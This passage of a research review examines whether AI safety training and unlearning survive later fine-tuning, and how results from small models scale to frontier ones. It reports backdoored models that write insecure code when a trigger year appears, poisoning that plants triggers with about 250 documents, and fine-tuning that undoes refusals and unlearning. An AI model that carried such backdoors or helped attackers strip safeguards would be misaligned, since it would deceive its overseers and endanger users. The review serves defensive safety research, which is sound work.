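The inverse proportion survives a closer look, but the claim that both fits get worse does not. Before $\mathcal D_3$ arrives, the model in this argument already has the shortest possible total code for $\mathcal D_1$ and $\mathcal D_2$. At a minimum, a tiny change leaves the total the same to first order. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the average code lengths for the two datasets, and $l=|\mathcal D_3|/|\mathcal D_2|$. Then at $l=0$,

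$$k\,\frac{dL_1}{dl}+\frac{dL_2}{dl}=0.$$

Anything that lengthens one code must shorten the other. The code for the alignment data does change $k$ times as fast, but it can get longer or shorter, depending on what $\mathcal D_3$ contains. If the datasets are independent, as Ji and colleagues assume, it gets shorter, so alignment would improve. Their proof reaches a different result because it uses an approximation that drops a term as large as the answer for the pretraining data. The proof also treats a rise in the compression score as a loss of fit, although the score is defined so that a rise means a shorter code.

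The corrected version still explains why a little data that contradicts the alignment training can undo it and a little data that resembles it can restore it, since a model's fit to a small dataset is easy to change.

A more basic problem is that the argument treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets at once, so their order makes no difference. If that were true, alignment data that made up a millionth of the total would have almost no effect. In practice it has a large effect because it comes after pretraining, and later training can undo that effect for the same reason.

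The argument doesn't predict an effect of model size either. Model size enters the argument through the depth of the tree, which cancels out, so the ratio $k$ depends only on the amounts of data. The claim that larger models are more elastic is therefore based on experiments, and Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis of it to future work.

### How fast larger models revert

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The good behaviour was either continuing film reviews in a positive tone or answering questions safely. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the opposite training began.

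They then repeated the test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The pattern was the same when the second stage used preference training instead of ordinary fine-tuning, and when the bad behaviour came first and the good one second. A 72B model also showed rebound, but that run shows only that the effect exists at that size.

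Ji and colleagues read the fast early fall as the pull of pretraining and the slow later fall as resistance to moving beyond it. Faster learning would produce the same curves. Suppose the score after $n$ opposing examples is

$$s(n)=s_{\text{end}}+(s_{\text{start}}-s_{\text{end}})\,e^{-rn},$$

where $r$ is the speed of learning. A model with twice the $r$ starts falling twice as fast. By the time the slower model has covered 86% of the distance, the faster one is falling only about a quarter as fast as the slower one. So both halves of the size trend could simply mean that larger models learn more from each example. The way to tell would be to train every model on some arbitrary new behaviour that neither pretraining nor alignment favours. If the larger models learned that just as much faster, there would be no need for a special pull towards pretraining.

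Another experiment held model size constant and varied the amount of pretraining, using checkpoints of the 1.1B model TinyLlama from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. Later checkpoints reverted faster at first. This fits elasticity, since $k$ grows with pretraining, but Aghajanyan and colleagues' work on intrinsic dimension suggests that longer pretraining also makes a model easier to fine-tune in general.

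Ji and colleagues also tested whether models resist alignment to begin with. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. The second direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, on models of 7B to 13B parameters. Some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the loss may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints' answers were more predictable.

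### Follow-ups from 2026

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* offers a different explanation of rebound, with no special role for pretraining. Let $S$ be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, $p^+$ its distribution over aligned answers and $p^-$ its distribution over the others. In the simplest case, where the answer is one token and training on one answer doesn't affect others directly, the rebound force is

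$$F=-S\sum_i (p_i^+)^2+(1-S)\sum_i (p_i^-)^2 .$$

The sums are large when the model always answers in nearly the same way. If both sums equal $c$, the force is $-0.8c$ at $S=0.9$ and $+0.8c$ at $S=0.1$. It is therefore easy to lower $S$ in a strongly aligned model, and equally easy to raise it in a strongly misaligned one.

The experiments, on models with 2B and 8B parameters, fit this symmetry. Models that had learned to give harmful advice recovered within a few steps of training on good advice. Models that had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence lost their safety faster than models with varied refusals. This difference could matter for unlearning methods that teach a single stock reply such as "I don't know".

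The same experiments also show that reversal is incomplete. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its behaviour returned to where it started. In one run, the original model gave the safe answers an average log-probability of −1.38 per token. After both stages of training, the average was −1.15 for a model with 128 steps of safety training and −1.04 for one with 1,024. Models with more safety training also relearned the safe behaviour faster. A pull back to the pretrained state can't explain this alone, because it should erase the difference.

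Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found partial support for elasticity when fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B separately on three sets of 3,000 ordinary instruction examples. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time before this training. Afterwards they succeeded 5.8% of the time with the set chosen for moderate gradients, 12.7% with the random set and 18.4% with the set chosen for the largest gradients. The large-gradient examples also left the model closest to its pretrained version, as elasticity predicts. But the sets were the same size, so the differences must come from which examples they contained.

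*Representational Inertia* (2026) adds evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of the earlier model usable. Feeding the earlier model's activations into a middle layer of the fine-tuned model can reverse the trained behaviour, even though the fine-tuned model's later layers still produce the answer. This result fits the wrapper account. None of the three follow-ups measured a trend with model size.

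### Larger models often forget earlier tasks less

In image experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, larger pretrained networks forgot earlier tasks less than smaller ones did, which would not be expected if larger models always reverted faster. Pretrained networks also forgot less than networks without pretraining, even when the researchers stopped some of the pretrained ones early so that they scored no higher on the first task. Their advantage therefore did not come only from learning that task better. Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting, whereas in TinyLlama it sped up reversion.

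The two results are compatible because the second stage of training differed between the studies. In Ramasesh and colleagues' study, it introduced new classes of object and didn't contradict the first stage. A network can learn to recognise frogs without changing how it recognises aeroplanes. In Ji and colleagues' study, the second stage taught the opposite of the first, so the model couldn't learn to write negative reviews without ceasing to write positive ones in reply to the same prompts.

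Ramasesh and colleagues also measured how well the networks still did on their pretraining task, sorting images into about 26,000 categories. The table shows accuracy on this task before and after fine-tuning on pictures of everyday objects and animals, or on photographs of house numbers.

| Network | Parameters | Before | After objects and animals | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
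| Transformer | 19.6M | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Transformer | 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet | 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

After training on house numbers, the smallest transformer kept 3% of its original accuracy and the largest kept 63%. Retention rose sharply with size among the transformers, but the results are evidence against the idea that a model always keeps what it learned from the most data. Pretraining on fourteen million images did not protect the smaller networks, and the ResNet lost almost all of its original accuracy despite its size. Brief retraining might have restored much of the lost accuracy, but this test would not show that.

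In their language experiments, Ramasesh and colleagues trained models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on Wikipedia for 10,000. The best combined accuracy on the two rose with model size. Larger models predict both kinds of text better anyway, so this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from remembering the reviews.

Larger models may seem to forget less partly because every model is given a similar amount of new data. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that fine-tuning raised the loss on earlier text by 3.1 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) in a 160M Pythia model but by only 0.10 in the 12B model. It attributes the difference to the larger model receiving far fewer tokens per parameter. The large models also forgot when given more tokens, so the forgetting was "deferred rather than absent". A safeguard that survives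 ten million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning in a large model might therefore not survive a billion.

The rest of the evidence is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and larger ones lost less. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) describes a study of language models from 1B to 7B parameters in which forgetting got worse with size. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites earlier findings that longer training can cancel the benefit of scale. *RL's Razor* and *CapTrack* found little or no general benefit from size in language models.

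### Backdoors in larger models

A backdoor is a useful test of durability because the model shows the behaviour only when a trigger is present. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied models that write safe code when the prompt states that it is one year and insert security flaws when it states that it is the next. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as finding that safety fine-tuning removes such behaviour less effectively from larger models than from smaller ones.

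This looks like the opposite of elasticity, since a behaviour added after pretraining became more durable with size. However, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in safety training, so the training removes the backdoor only if its effect on ordinary prompts spreads to prompts with the trigger. If larger models separate the two kinds of prompt better, less of that effect will spread.

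LAT might reduce this problem, because its perturbations can affect the activations much as the trigger does. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to remove backdoors at only one model size, so it is unclear whether LAT would become more or less effective as models grow.

### Learning from a few harmful examples

Bowen and colleagues measured how readily 24 open models pick up bad behaviour. The models came from eight families and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each trained on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. The harmful examples taught the model to comply with dangerous requests, to adopt a political bias, or to insert security flaws when the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers scored the behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the score each model had before training, and regressed the difference on the logarithm of model size.

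| Behaviour | Coefficient after five passes | p-value | Implied change for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | +0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Backdoor in code | 0.024 | 0.129 | +0.06 |

The last column assumes natural logarithms. Larger models learned more of the first two behaviours, but the backdoor trend could be due to chance. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions learned less of the harmful-request and political-bias behaviours. Excluding Gemma 2, the trend was statistically significant for all three behaviours after five passes. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made the larger Gemma models resistant, or that the 2B version may be unusually vulnerable.

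A higher score for harmful requests may partly reflect better answers from larger models rather than weaker refusals, as with TAMPERBENCH's 32B and 70B results. All the models were also trained with the same learning rate and the same kind of low-rank update, which may suit some sizes better than others. Bowen and colleagues propose comparing the trends for harmful and harmless behaviours, which is close to the control that the rebound experiments lack.

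### Does a larger model need more poisoned data?

Every model was fine-tuned on the same number of examples. In pretraining, larger models usually train on more text, which might dilute a fixed number of bad documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, though some runs of the two smallest sizes used half or double that. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

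A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model, so their share fell 22-fold while the effect stayed about the same. Doubling or halving the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

This is hard to reconcile with elasticity if a dataset's pull depends on its total size, but it makes sense if only text about the same situation counts. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't train the model to respond differently to it. The same may be true of refusals. Trillions of tokens of web text include relatively few cases of an assistant answering a dangerous request, so total pretraining tokens are probably a poor measure of how strongly pretraining opposes safety training.

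The constant number of documents is also weak evidence against the idea that larger models learn more from each example. If they did, the 13B model should have needed fewer documents than the 600M one. But the study tried only three amounts, so it could have missed a modest difference.

Souly and colleagues tested how long a backdoor lasts by planting a different one in Pythia-6.9B that made the model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining from a halfway checkpoint, with poisoned text mixed in, until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued with clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training batches. They tested only one model size, so the result can't confirm the trend Hubinger and colleagues found.

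### Alignment midtraining

Developers could try to make good behaviour more durable by teaching it earlier in training. Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, and found that this changed the models' own behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the method on a model about the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model from 2025.

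They made three versions. The first was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the aligned action, the second was trained on the same number in which AIs choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

After all this training, the versions still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On more realistic conversations, the version trained on documents about good AIs was about as aligned as the one trained on documents about bad AIs, with two exceptions, one favouring each version. Both usually did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, all three averaged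 about the same.

The documents therefore had a lasting but narrow effect. It is unclear how much of their effect later training erased, because what they taught may never have spread to conversations. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few and that starting earlier might work better. Starting during pretraining helped DETER, but DETER targets knowledge, while this study concerned propensities.

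The study used a model closer to the frontier than most in this field, but it tested only one model size. Its weaker results could be due to size, heavier reinforcement learning or different tests.

### First, most or last?

When later training directly contradicts earlier training, it has usually overridden it at every model size. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred examples were enough to reverse much of what models had learned from thousands. Being trained first doesn't obviously protect a behaviour, although some trace of the earlier training tends to remain.

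The total amount of data matters less than elasticity implies. More pretraining made TinyLlama revert faster. But 250 documents were as effective among 260 billion tokens as among 12 billion, and image classifiers lost most of what they had learned from 14 million images. The amount of data that bears on the same kind of prompt is probably what matters.

Model size seems to affect how quickly and how precisely the latest training works. The table groups the main results by whether the later training data contradicts the earlier behaviour.

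| Later training | What happened in larger models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts it | Fine-tuned behaviour fell faster at first | Ji and colleagues |
| Contradicts it | Models learned harmful compliance more readily, except in Gemma 2 | Bowen and colleagues |
| Concerns something else | Image classifiers forgot earlier tasks less | Ramasesh and colleagues |
| Leaves out the trigger | Backdoors survived safety training better | Hubinger and colleagues |

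The evidence for speed is better than the evidence for precision, since several studies of language models found no consistent reduction in forgetting.

If the pattern holds for unlearning, whether unlearning lasts longer in a larger model depends on what the model is fine-tuned on afterwards. Fine-tuning on the forgotten material directly contradicts the unlearning, so it should take fewer examples to undo it in a larger model, although the number of tokens needed to undo RMU hardly changed between 113M and 1.03B parameters. Fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as a customer's legal documents, should weaken the unlearning less in a larger model, at least for the same number of tokens.

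One experiment could test both predictions. Researchers would give several sizes of one model family the same safeguard, with settings tuned for each size, then fine-tune separate copies on data that reverses the safeguard, unrelated data, or data that teaches an arbitrary new behaviour. Training on the new behaviour would show how much faster larger models learn in general. After adjusting for that difference, the safeguard should still disappear faster in larger models if elasticity is right, but not if they only learn faster.

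## What can small-model experiments show about frontier systems?

Nobody has published a series of unlearning or latent robustness experiments that reaches frontier scale, so conclusions about frontier models have to be inferred from smaller ones. Experiments on small models are useful for finding flaws in a method, and they often show correctly that it has some effect. They are less reliable for choosing between methods, and they give almost no idea how large an effect will be in a model a thousand times the size. Failures probably carry over to larger models more often than successes do, perhaps partly because most safeguards fail at every size, but there are clear exceptions.

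### What has to carry over

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat experiments on language models as a problem of cause and effect. If $\psi$ is the full recipe for training a model, $a$ a change to that recipe and $y$ the outcome of interest, the effect of the change is

$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi],$$

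where $y(\varnothing)$ is the outcome without the change. For unlearning, $a$ could be RMU and $y$ the number of tokens an attacker needs to undo it. A researcher measures the effect with a small model's recipe and wants to know it for a frontier model's.

Such an estimate can go wrong in four ways. There may be too few runs to trust it (statistical validity). Something other than the change may have caused the difference (internal validity). The effect may not hold for the recipe we care about (external validity). Or the experiment may have changed or measured the wrong thing (construct validity).

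Experiments that train small models from scratch can do well on the first two, because researchers can do many runs and vary one thing at a time. Their weakness is external validity. König and colleagues point out that small experiments alone can never establish it, because only a larger experiment can show whether a result holds at a larger size.

Studies of existing models can test larger sizes, with less control over other differences between the models. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters, but these came from different families, so an apparent effect of size could have another cause.

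Benchmarks such as TOFU have a construct validity problem because researchers add the facts by fine-tuning before removing them. König and colleagues criticise this kind of shortcut because fine-tuning usually repeats its examples many times, while pretraining typically passes over its data once. They warn that the shortcut makes models look more likely to leak private data than they are. It probably also makes unlearning look easier than it is, as the results of Chew and colleagues suggest. A larger model doesn't solve the problem, because even a 70B model tested on TOFU has learned the facts in an unrepresentative way.

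### Do failures transfer better than successes?

At any one model size, it is easier to show that a safeguard fails than that it works. A safeguard has to withstand every attack, so one successful attack is enough to show failure, but surviving ten attacks doesn't show that it would survive an eleventh. However, a failure at one size doesn't show that the same safeguard would fail at another.

Failures would also seem to transfer better than successes if most safeguards fail at every scale, even if small-model tests were equally accurate for good and bad safeguards. Suppose researchers test 100 safeguards on small models, 10 of which would work at frontier scale, and the tests correctly predict the frontier result for 80% of each group. Then 8 of the 10 good safeguards and 18 of the 90 bad ones would pass. Only 31% of the successes (8 of 26) would carry over, compared with 97% of the failures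 (72 of 74).

To separate the quality of the test from this effect, let $a$ now be the probability that a safeguard passes the small-model test if it fails at frontier scale (a false hope), and $b$ the probability that it fails the test if it works at frontier scale (a false alarm). Passing multiplies the odds that the safeguard works by $(1-b)/a$, and failing multiplies the odds that it doesn't by $(1-a)/b$. If both probabilities are below one half, a failure is stronger evidence than a success exactly when $a>b$, so the common view is right about the test itself only if the false-hope rate is higher than the false-alarm rate.

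If fine-tuning undoes a post-hoc safeguard in a small model, it will probably undo the same safeguard in a frontier model. Fine-tuning quickly undid RMU in small models and at 7B and 8B, circuit breaking and LAT failed at 8B, and ordinary refusals were as fragile at 70B as at 8B. These safeguards probably fail because the knowledge or behaviour remains in the weights, and there is little reason to think that larger models would be different.

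Poor tuning is a common reason that small-model experiments wrongly suggest a method fails. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many randomly chosen settings. At 4M, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134M. At those rates, four random tries have a 28% chance of finding a good setting at 4M and a 73% chance at 134M. If unlearning behaves the same way, a method that fails in a very small model after a brief search may have failed only because its settings were wrong.

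A method can also fail on small models because its effect grows with model size. Suppose a developer decides in advance to use a safeguard only if it makes relearning at least ten times as hard as document filtering does. DETER would fail at 113M and 224M parameters, where the factors were about 3 and 4, and pass at 521M and 1.03B, where they were about 14 and 20.

The timing of DETER's suppression is another counterexample. Glarou and Jaggi measured the trade-off between resistance to relearning and loss of general ability. In the two smaller models, suppressing from the start of pretraining gave a worse trade-off than starting later, but at 521M the two were close. They also compared gradient ascent with six other suppression losses at 113M and tested only the best ones at 224M. This saves compute, but it would eliminate any loss that needs a larger model to work well.

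Some failures reflect the limits of the small model. In tests by Howe and colleagues, only Qwen models with at least 3B parameters reliably refused harmful requests before any attack, so a defence that depends on recognising harm could fail in a smaller model for that reason alone. Damage to other abilities may also not carry over to larger models, since DETER damaged biology performance less as models grew.

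A method's failure on a small model is most likely to transfer to larger models when a strong attack brings back something that was still in the weights. If the method failed because of its settings, its side effects or the small model's limited ability, it is worth testing again on a larger model.

### Successes that transfer only in part

*Position* (2025) makes the optimistic case that safety interventions found in small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones. Its main evidence is an experiment on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Researchers found the vectors in models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for larger models, where they usually worked almost as well as vectors made for the larger models.

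This is good evidence that models of different sizes represent some behaviours in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about tamper resistance, because the test measures whether a developer can change a model's behaviour, while an unlearning method has to keep a change in place when someone else tries to reverse it. If the translation also works for attackers, it could make attacks easier to transfer.

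An intervention can also transfer while its side effects change. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a patch that restores safety in fine-tuned models without further training. The researchers developed it on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, then applied one configuration to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-27B and four fine-tuned versions of each. On average, the safety score of the fine-tuned versions rose by 1.3 percentage points for Llama and 5.6 for Qwen. General ability rose by 1.6 points for Llama but fell by 2.5 for Qwen. Someone who had seen only the 8B result would not have expected that loss, though the models come from different families, so size may not be the cause.

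### Will the best method stay the best?

More runs on small models can't settle which method will be best in a large one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) explains why with a simple identity. Let $L_s(r)$ be the loss of method $r$ in the small model, $L_t(r)$ its loss in the large one, and $\delta(r)=L_t(r)-L_s(r)$. For methods $a$ and $b$,

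$$L_t(b)-L_t(a)=\big[L_s(b)-L_s(a)\big]+\big[\delta(b)-\delta(a)\big].$$

Rerunning the small experiment measures the difference between the two methods at that size more precisely, but it doesn't show how differently they respond to size. The paper used this distinction to study how often to repeat a limited dataset. At 35M parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but at 80M, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats.

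The same identity applies to the logarithm of the number of tokens an attacker needs for relearning. At 1.03B parameters, an attacker needed 9.4 times as many tokens against DETER as against token filtering. A trillion-parameter model is 971 times as large, so for token filtering to catch up at that size, the tokens needed against it would have to grow with model size by an exponent $\ln 9.4/\ln 971$, or about 0.33, higher than DETER's. Between the two largest models, they grew no faster than DETER's. However, when the attacker's goal was to answer medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi found that token filtering caught up with DETER earlier in the attack at 1.03B than at 521M. The ranking could therefore change with the choice of test.

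The ranking of data filtering above post-hoc unlearning is fairly secure for knowledge, because the margin was large at 6.9B, the order was the same in smaller models, and there is a plausible reason for it. The difference between token filtering and RMU at 113M is so small that it is almost useless as a guide to larger models.

### When small models predict the effect of data

The best direct evidence for using small models as proxies comes from work on pretraining data, so it is more relevant to filtering than to unlearning or LAT. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured their loss on six tests. They then checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss on a test also gave the largest model a low loss on it.

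Losses in a 57M model were highly correlated with those in the 760M model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. The correlations were weaker for a 40M model, which took 370 times less compute than the 760M model, but mainly on two tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Both ask factual questions, although SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. The weaker correlations on these tests are a little worrying for unlearning, which usually aims to remove facts.

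Khaddaj and colleagues found that on two benchmarks, small proxy models that did no better than random guessing still had losses that closely tracked those of the larger model. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8B were too weak for medical benchmarks to show whether filtering worked. The result from Khaddaj and colleagues suggests that measuring loss on the correct answers could reveal an effect that accuracy misses.

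Proxies did worse when researchers used them to choose individual training examples. The benefit to the 760M model began to fall once the proxy took about a quarter of that model's training compute. All these results concern loss straight after pretraining, and the largest language model has only 760 million parameters, so they don't show whether small models can predict the outcome of an attack.

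Training settings also affect how well small-model results predict those of larger models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) ranked datasets using models of around 100 million parameters and compared the rankings with those from larger models. The rank correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 with much lower ones. The learning rate that makes a small model the best proxy may therefore differ from the one that makes it perform best.

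Lourie and colleagues are more cautious about research that changes the data. Models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when their losses are equal, so loss can stand in for ability. Changing the data breaks this link. In the medical experiments, for example, filtered models could match an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles while doing worse on medical questions.

### How far can a trend be extended?

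DETER has the most encouraging trend of any method so far, but four small models provide little evidence about a frontier model. The table extrapolates DETER's advantage over document filtering to a trillion parameters, as an illustration rather than a forecast. Every row starts from the measured factor of 20.36 at 1.03B parameters and assumes that the advantage grows as a power of model size, but each row takes the exponent from a different pair of models.

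| Models that set the exponent | Exponent | Advantage at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 113M and 224M | 0.42 | 370 |
| 521M and 1.03B | 0.60 | about 1,250 |
| 113M and 1.03B | 0.86 | 7,500 |
| 224M and 521M | 1.42 | 363,000 |

If undoing document filtering still took 0.10 million tokens, an attacker would need 37 million tokens in the first case and 36 billion in the last. Ignoring memory limits, the computation on one data-centre GPU would take about six days in the first case and 17 years in the last. We can't determine from the data which estimate is closer to the truth.

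Small errors grow quickly over such a distance. Suppose we draw a line through models of size $N_1$ and $N_2$, the larger being $N_2$, and extend it to $N_*$. If the measurement at $N_2$ is too high by a factor $f$, the prediction is too high by

$$f^{\,1+\ln(N_*/N_2)/\ln(N_2/N_1)}.$$

A 20% error in the 1.03B result changes the prediction by a factor of 2.1 when it is extrapolated from the smallest and largest DETER models, and by a factor of 7.5 when it is extrapolated from the two largest, which are closer in size. An error that large is quite possible, because each size had only one pretraining run and the largest model used a gentler suppression setting.

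DETER's advantage could also stop growing as models get larger, if they can learn from the medical text that a filter misses while still satisfying the suppression objective. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that without filtering, a larger model might have enough capacity both to learn medicine from ordinary training and to satisfy that objective.

Extending the wrong kind of curve can give an impossible answer. Before unlearning, the Qwen2.5 models' scores for reproducing TOFU answers grew with model size to the power of 0.269. From 7 billion to a trillion parameters, that implies growth by a factor of

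$$\left(\frac{1{,}000}{7}\right)^{0.269}\approx 3.8.$$

But the score can't exceed 1, and Di Gennaro and colleagues note that it was already close to that limit at 7B. A curve with a ceiling avoids predicting scores above 1. Suppose a score rises from 0.45 at 0.5B to 0.90 at 7B. A power law through those points predicts about 3.3 at a trillion parameters, while a straight line in log odds predicts 0.999, even though both fit the two points perfectly. Scores after unlearning have a similar problem at the bottom of the scale, because a multiple-choice score near chance has little room to fall even if a method removes much more knowledge.

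Even a curve of the right form may not show which of two designs will do better at larger scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale activations. They fitted curves in which the loss falls towards a final level as models grow. The curves predicted that the design that did worse in the tested range would eventually overtake the other if each had its own final level, but never if they shared one. The data could not determine the final levels, so they recommend trusting the curves mainly near the sizes tested.

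Safety trends can reverse over a small increase in model size. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the share of unsafe answers from Gemma-3 models was 6.2% at 1B, 8.6% at 4B and 15.6% at 12B. A power law fitted to the 1B and 12B results predicts about 21% at 27B, but the measured share was 14.5%.

Extrapolation has worked well for pretraining loss. König and colleagues cite a 67B model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But researchers have tested loss predictions many times. Predictions of how much training a model needs to relearn removed knowledge have no comparable record, and a smooth curve through four points doesn't make up for that.

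### What differs besides size

Frontier models differ from small test models in more than parameter count. The models in the medical experiments were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the O'Brien models on about 80. TinyLlama had been trained on about 2,700 by the end of its run, and its later checkpoints reverted faster after fine-tuning than its earlier ones. Tests on a small model with a short training run could therefore make a safeguard seem to last longer than it would in a frontier model, even if size itself makes no difference.

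Reinforcement learning can build abilities that don't come from any one document. None of the relearning series included this kind of training, so they could not have shown a rise like the one in Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

Models that write out their reasoning can also combine several facts to reach a missing one. Many unlearning tests don't allow for this, because they measure the probability of a short answer straight after the question. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for a measure on small models that predicts reasoning scores in models of up to 32B, because small models' ordinary scores may not predict them. Nobody has yet shown that results on a small model can predict whether a large one will recover unlearned knowledge by reasoning. A model with access to search or other tools can also look up what it never learned.

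Many of the largest open models have a mixture-of-experts design, so it is unclear whether "size" in a scaling trend should mean total or active parameters. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, DETER's exponent of 0.86 gives a predicted advantage of 7,500 if we count all the parameters but only about 570 if we count the active ones. The design could also affect unlearning directly, because fine-tuning on the forget set might leave knowledge intact in experts that the forget text rarely uses. This is speculation, and experiments on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, can't test it.

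Small-model experiments also use medicine, Spanish and invented authors as harmless removal targets, in place of knowledge that small models mostly can't acquire. König and colleagues note that by definition nobody can study an emergent ability in models below the size at which it appears. There may be a similar limit for facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears, but that this relationship probably doesn't hold in very small models, which produce generic inventions instead of half-remembered facts. Removing knowledge from such a model would show very little, because it has hardly any to remove.

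The finding that proxies can be useful at chance accuracy partly answers this problem. It applies best to knowledge that builds up gradually and shows in the loss before it shows in the answers. It applies less well to a skill such as exploiting a software flaw, which requires many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 1% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it about 67% of the time. If the weaker model almost never succeeds with a safeguard in place, the safeguard may have done nothing, because that model would almost always fail without it.

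### Should safety researchers work on small models?

These limits have led to a wider dispute about research strategy. Anthropic said in 2023 that the need to do safety research on frontier systems was a major reason for its existence. The same year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. On this view, some behaviours and defences appear only in capable models, so research on weak ones can miss the problems that matter most. Critics reply that this conclusion is convenient for companies that want to build such models anyway.

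A 2026 review of 477 AI safety papers and blog posts offers some support to the critics. It classified only 13 (2.7%) as needing frontier models for their central result. Weaker models or no models were enough for 64%. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed frontier models, although a larger share of those papers and posts benefited from them.

A language model did the review's grading, and its grades exactly matched a person's on only five of the ten items checked. The review also could not include unpublished work inside AI companies. More importantly, it assessed whether researchers could establish a result without frontier models, not whether the result holds in them. It placed the LAT paper by Casper and colleagues among those for which weaker models were sufficient. Weaker models were enough for what the paper showed, but nobody knows how well LAT works at frontier scale.

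*AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* accepts that the case against studying today's weaker models is "mostly right", but gives two reasons to study them anyway. First, developers may still rely on such models in the future, because these may be the most capable models they can be confident aren't working against them. Second, once AI systems do much of the work of designing and running experiments, compute could limit safety research more than labour does, which would favour small experiments.

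The essay gives an example in which an AI researcher uses 1,000 passes through its network to design an experiment, and running the experiment takes a million. It would then be worth using ten times as many passes on design to find an equally useful experiment on a model that takes a hundredth of the compute to run. This would cut the total from 1,001,000 passes of the large model to the equivalent of 20,000. The reduction depends entirely on the small experiment being equally useful, which is in doubt for unlearning.

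The two sides disagree less than they seem to, at least on unlearning. Small models are the only affordable way to repeat pretraining many times, and they have already revealed flaws that later appeared in larger models. But a developer deciding whether to release a frontier model needs to know how that model behaves under attack. *Position* suggests a useful compromise: requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models. If developers trained these on the same kinds of data and with the same methods, outside researchers could study models trained much more like the frontier ones. The effect of size would remain untested, but many of the other differences would shrink.

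### What a study needs to report

The evidence a study should provide depends on the kind of claim it makes about larger models. The table lists what a reader needs to judge each kind of claim.

| Claim about larger models | What the study should report |
|---|---|
| The method will fail | How widely the researchers searched for good settings, whether the method failed through relearning or side effects, and whether it improved with size |
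| The method will work | The strongest attack found at each size, its full cost, and the method's effect on other abilities |
| One method will beat another | The margin at two or more sizes, with separate tuning for each method and size |
| The trend will continue | A prediction made in advance for a larger model, its margin of error, and the result |

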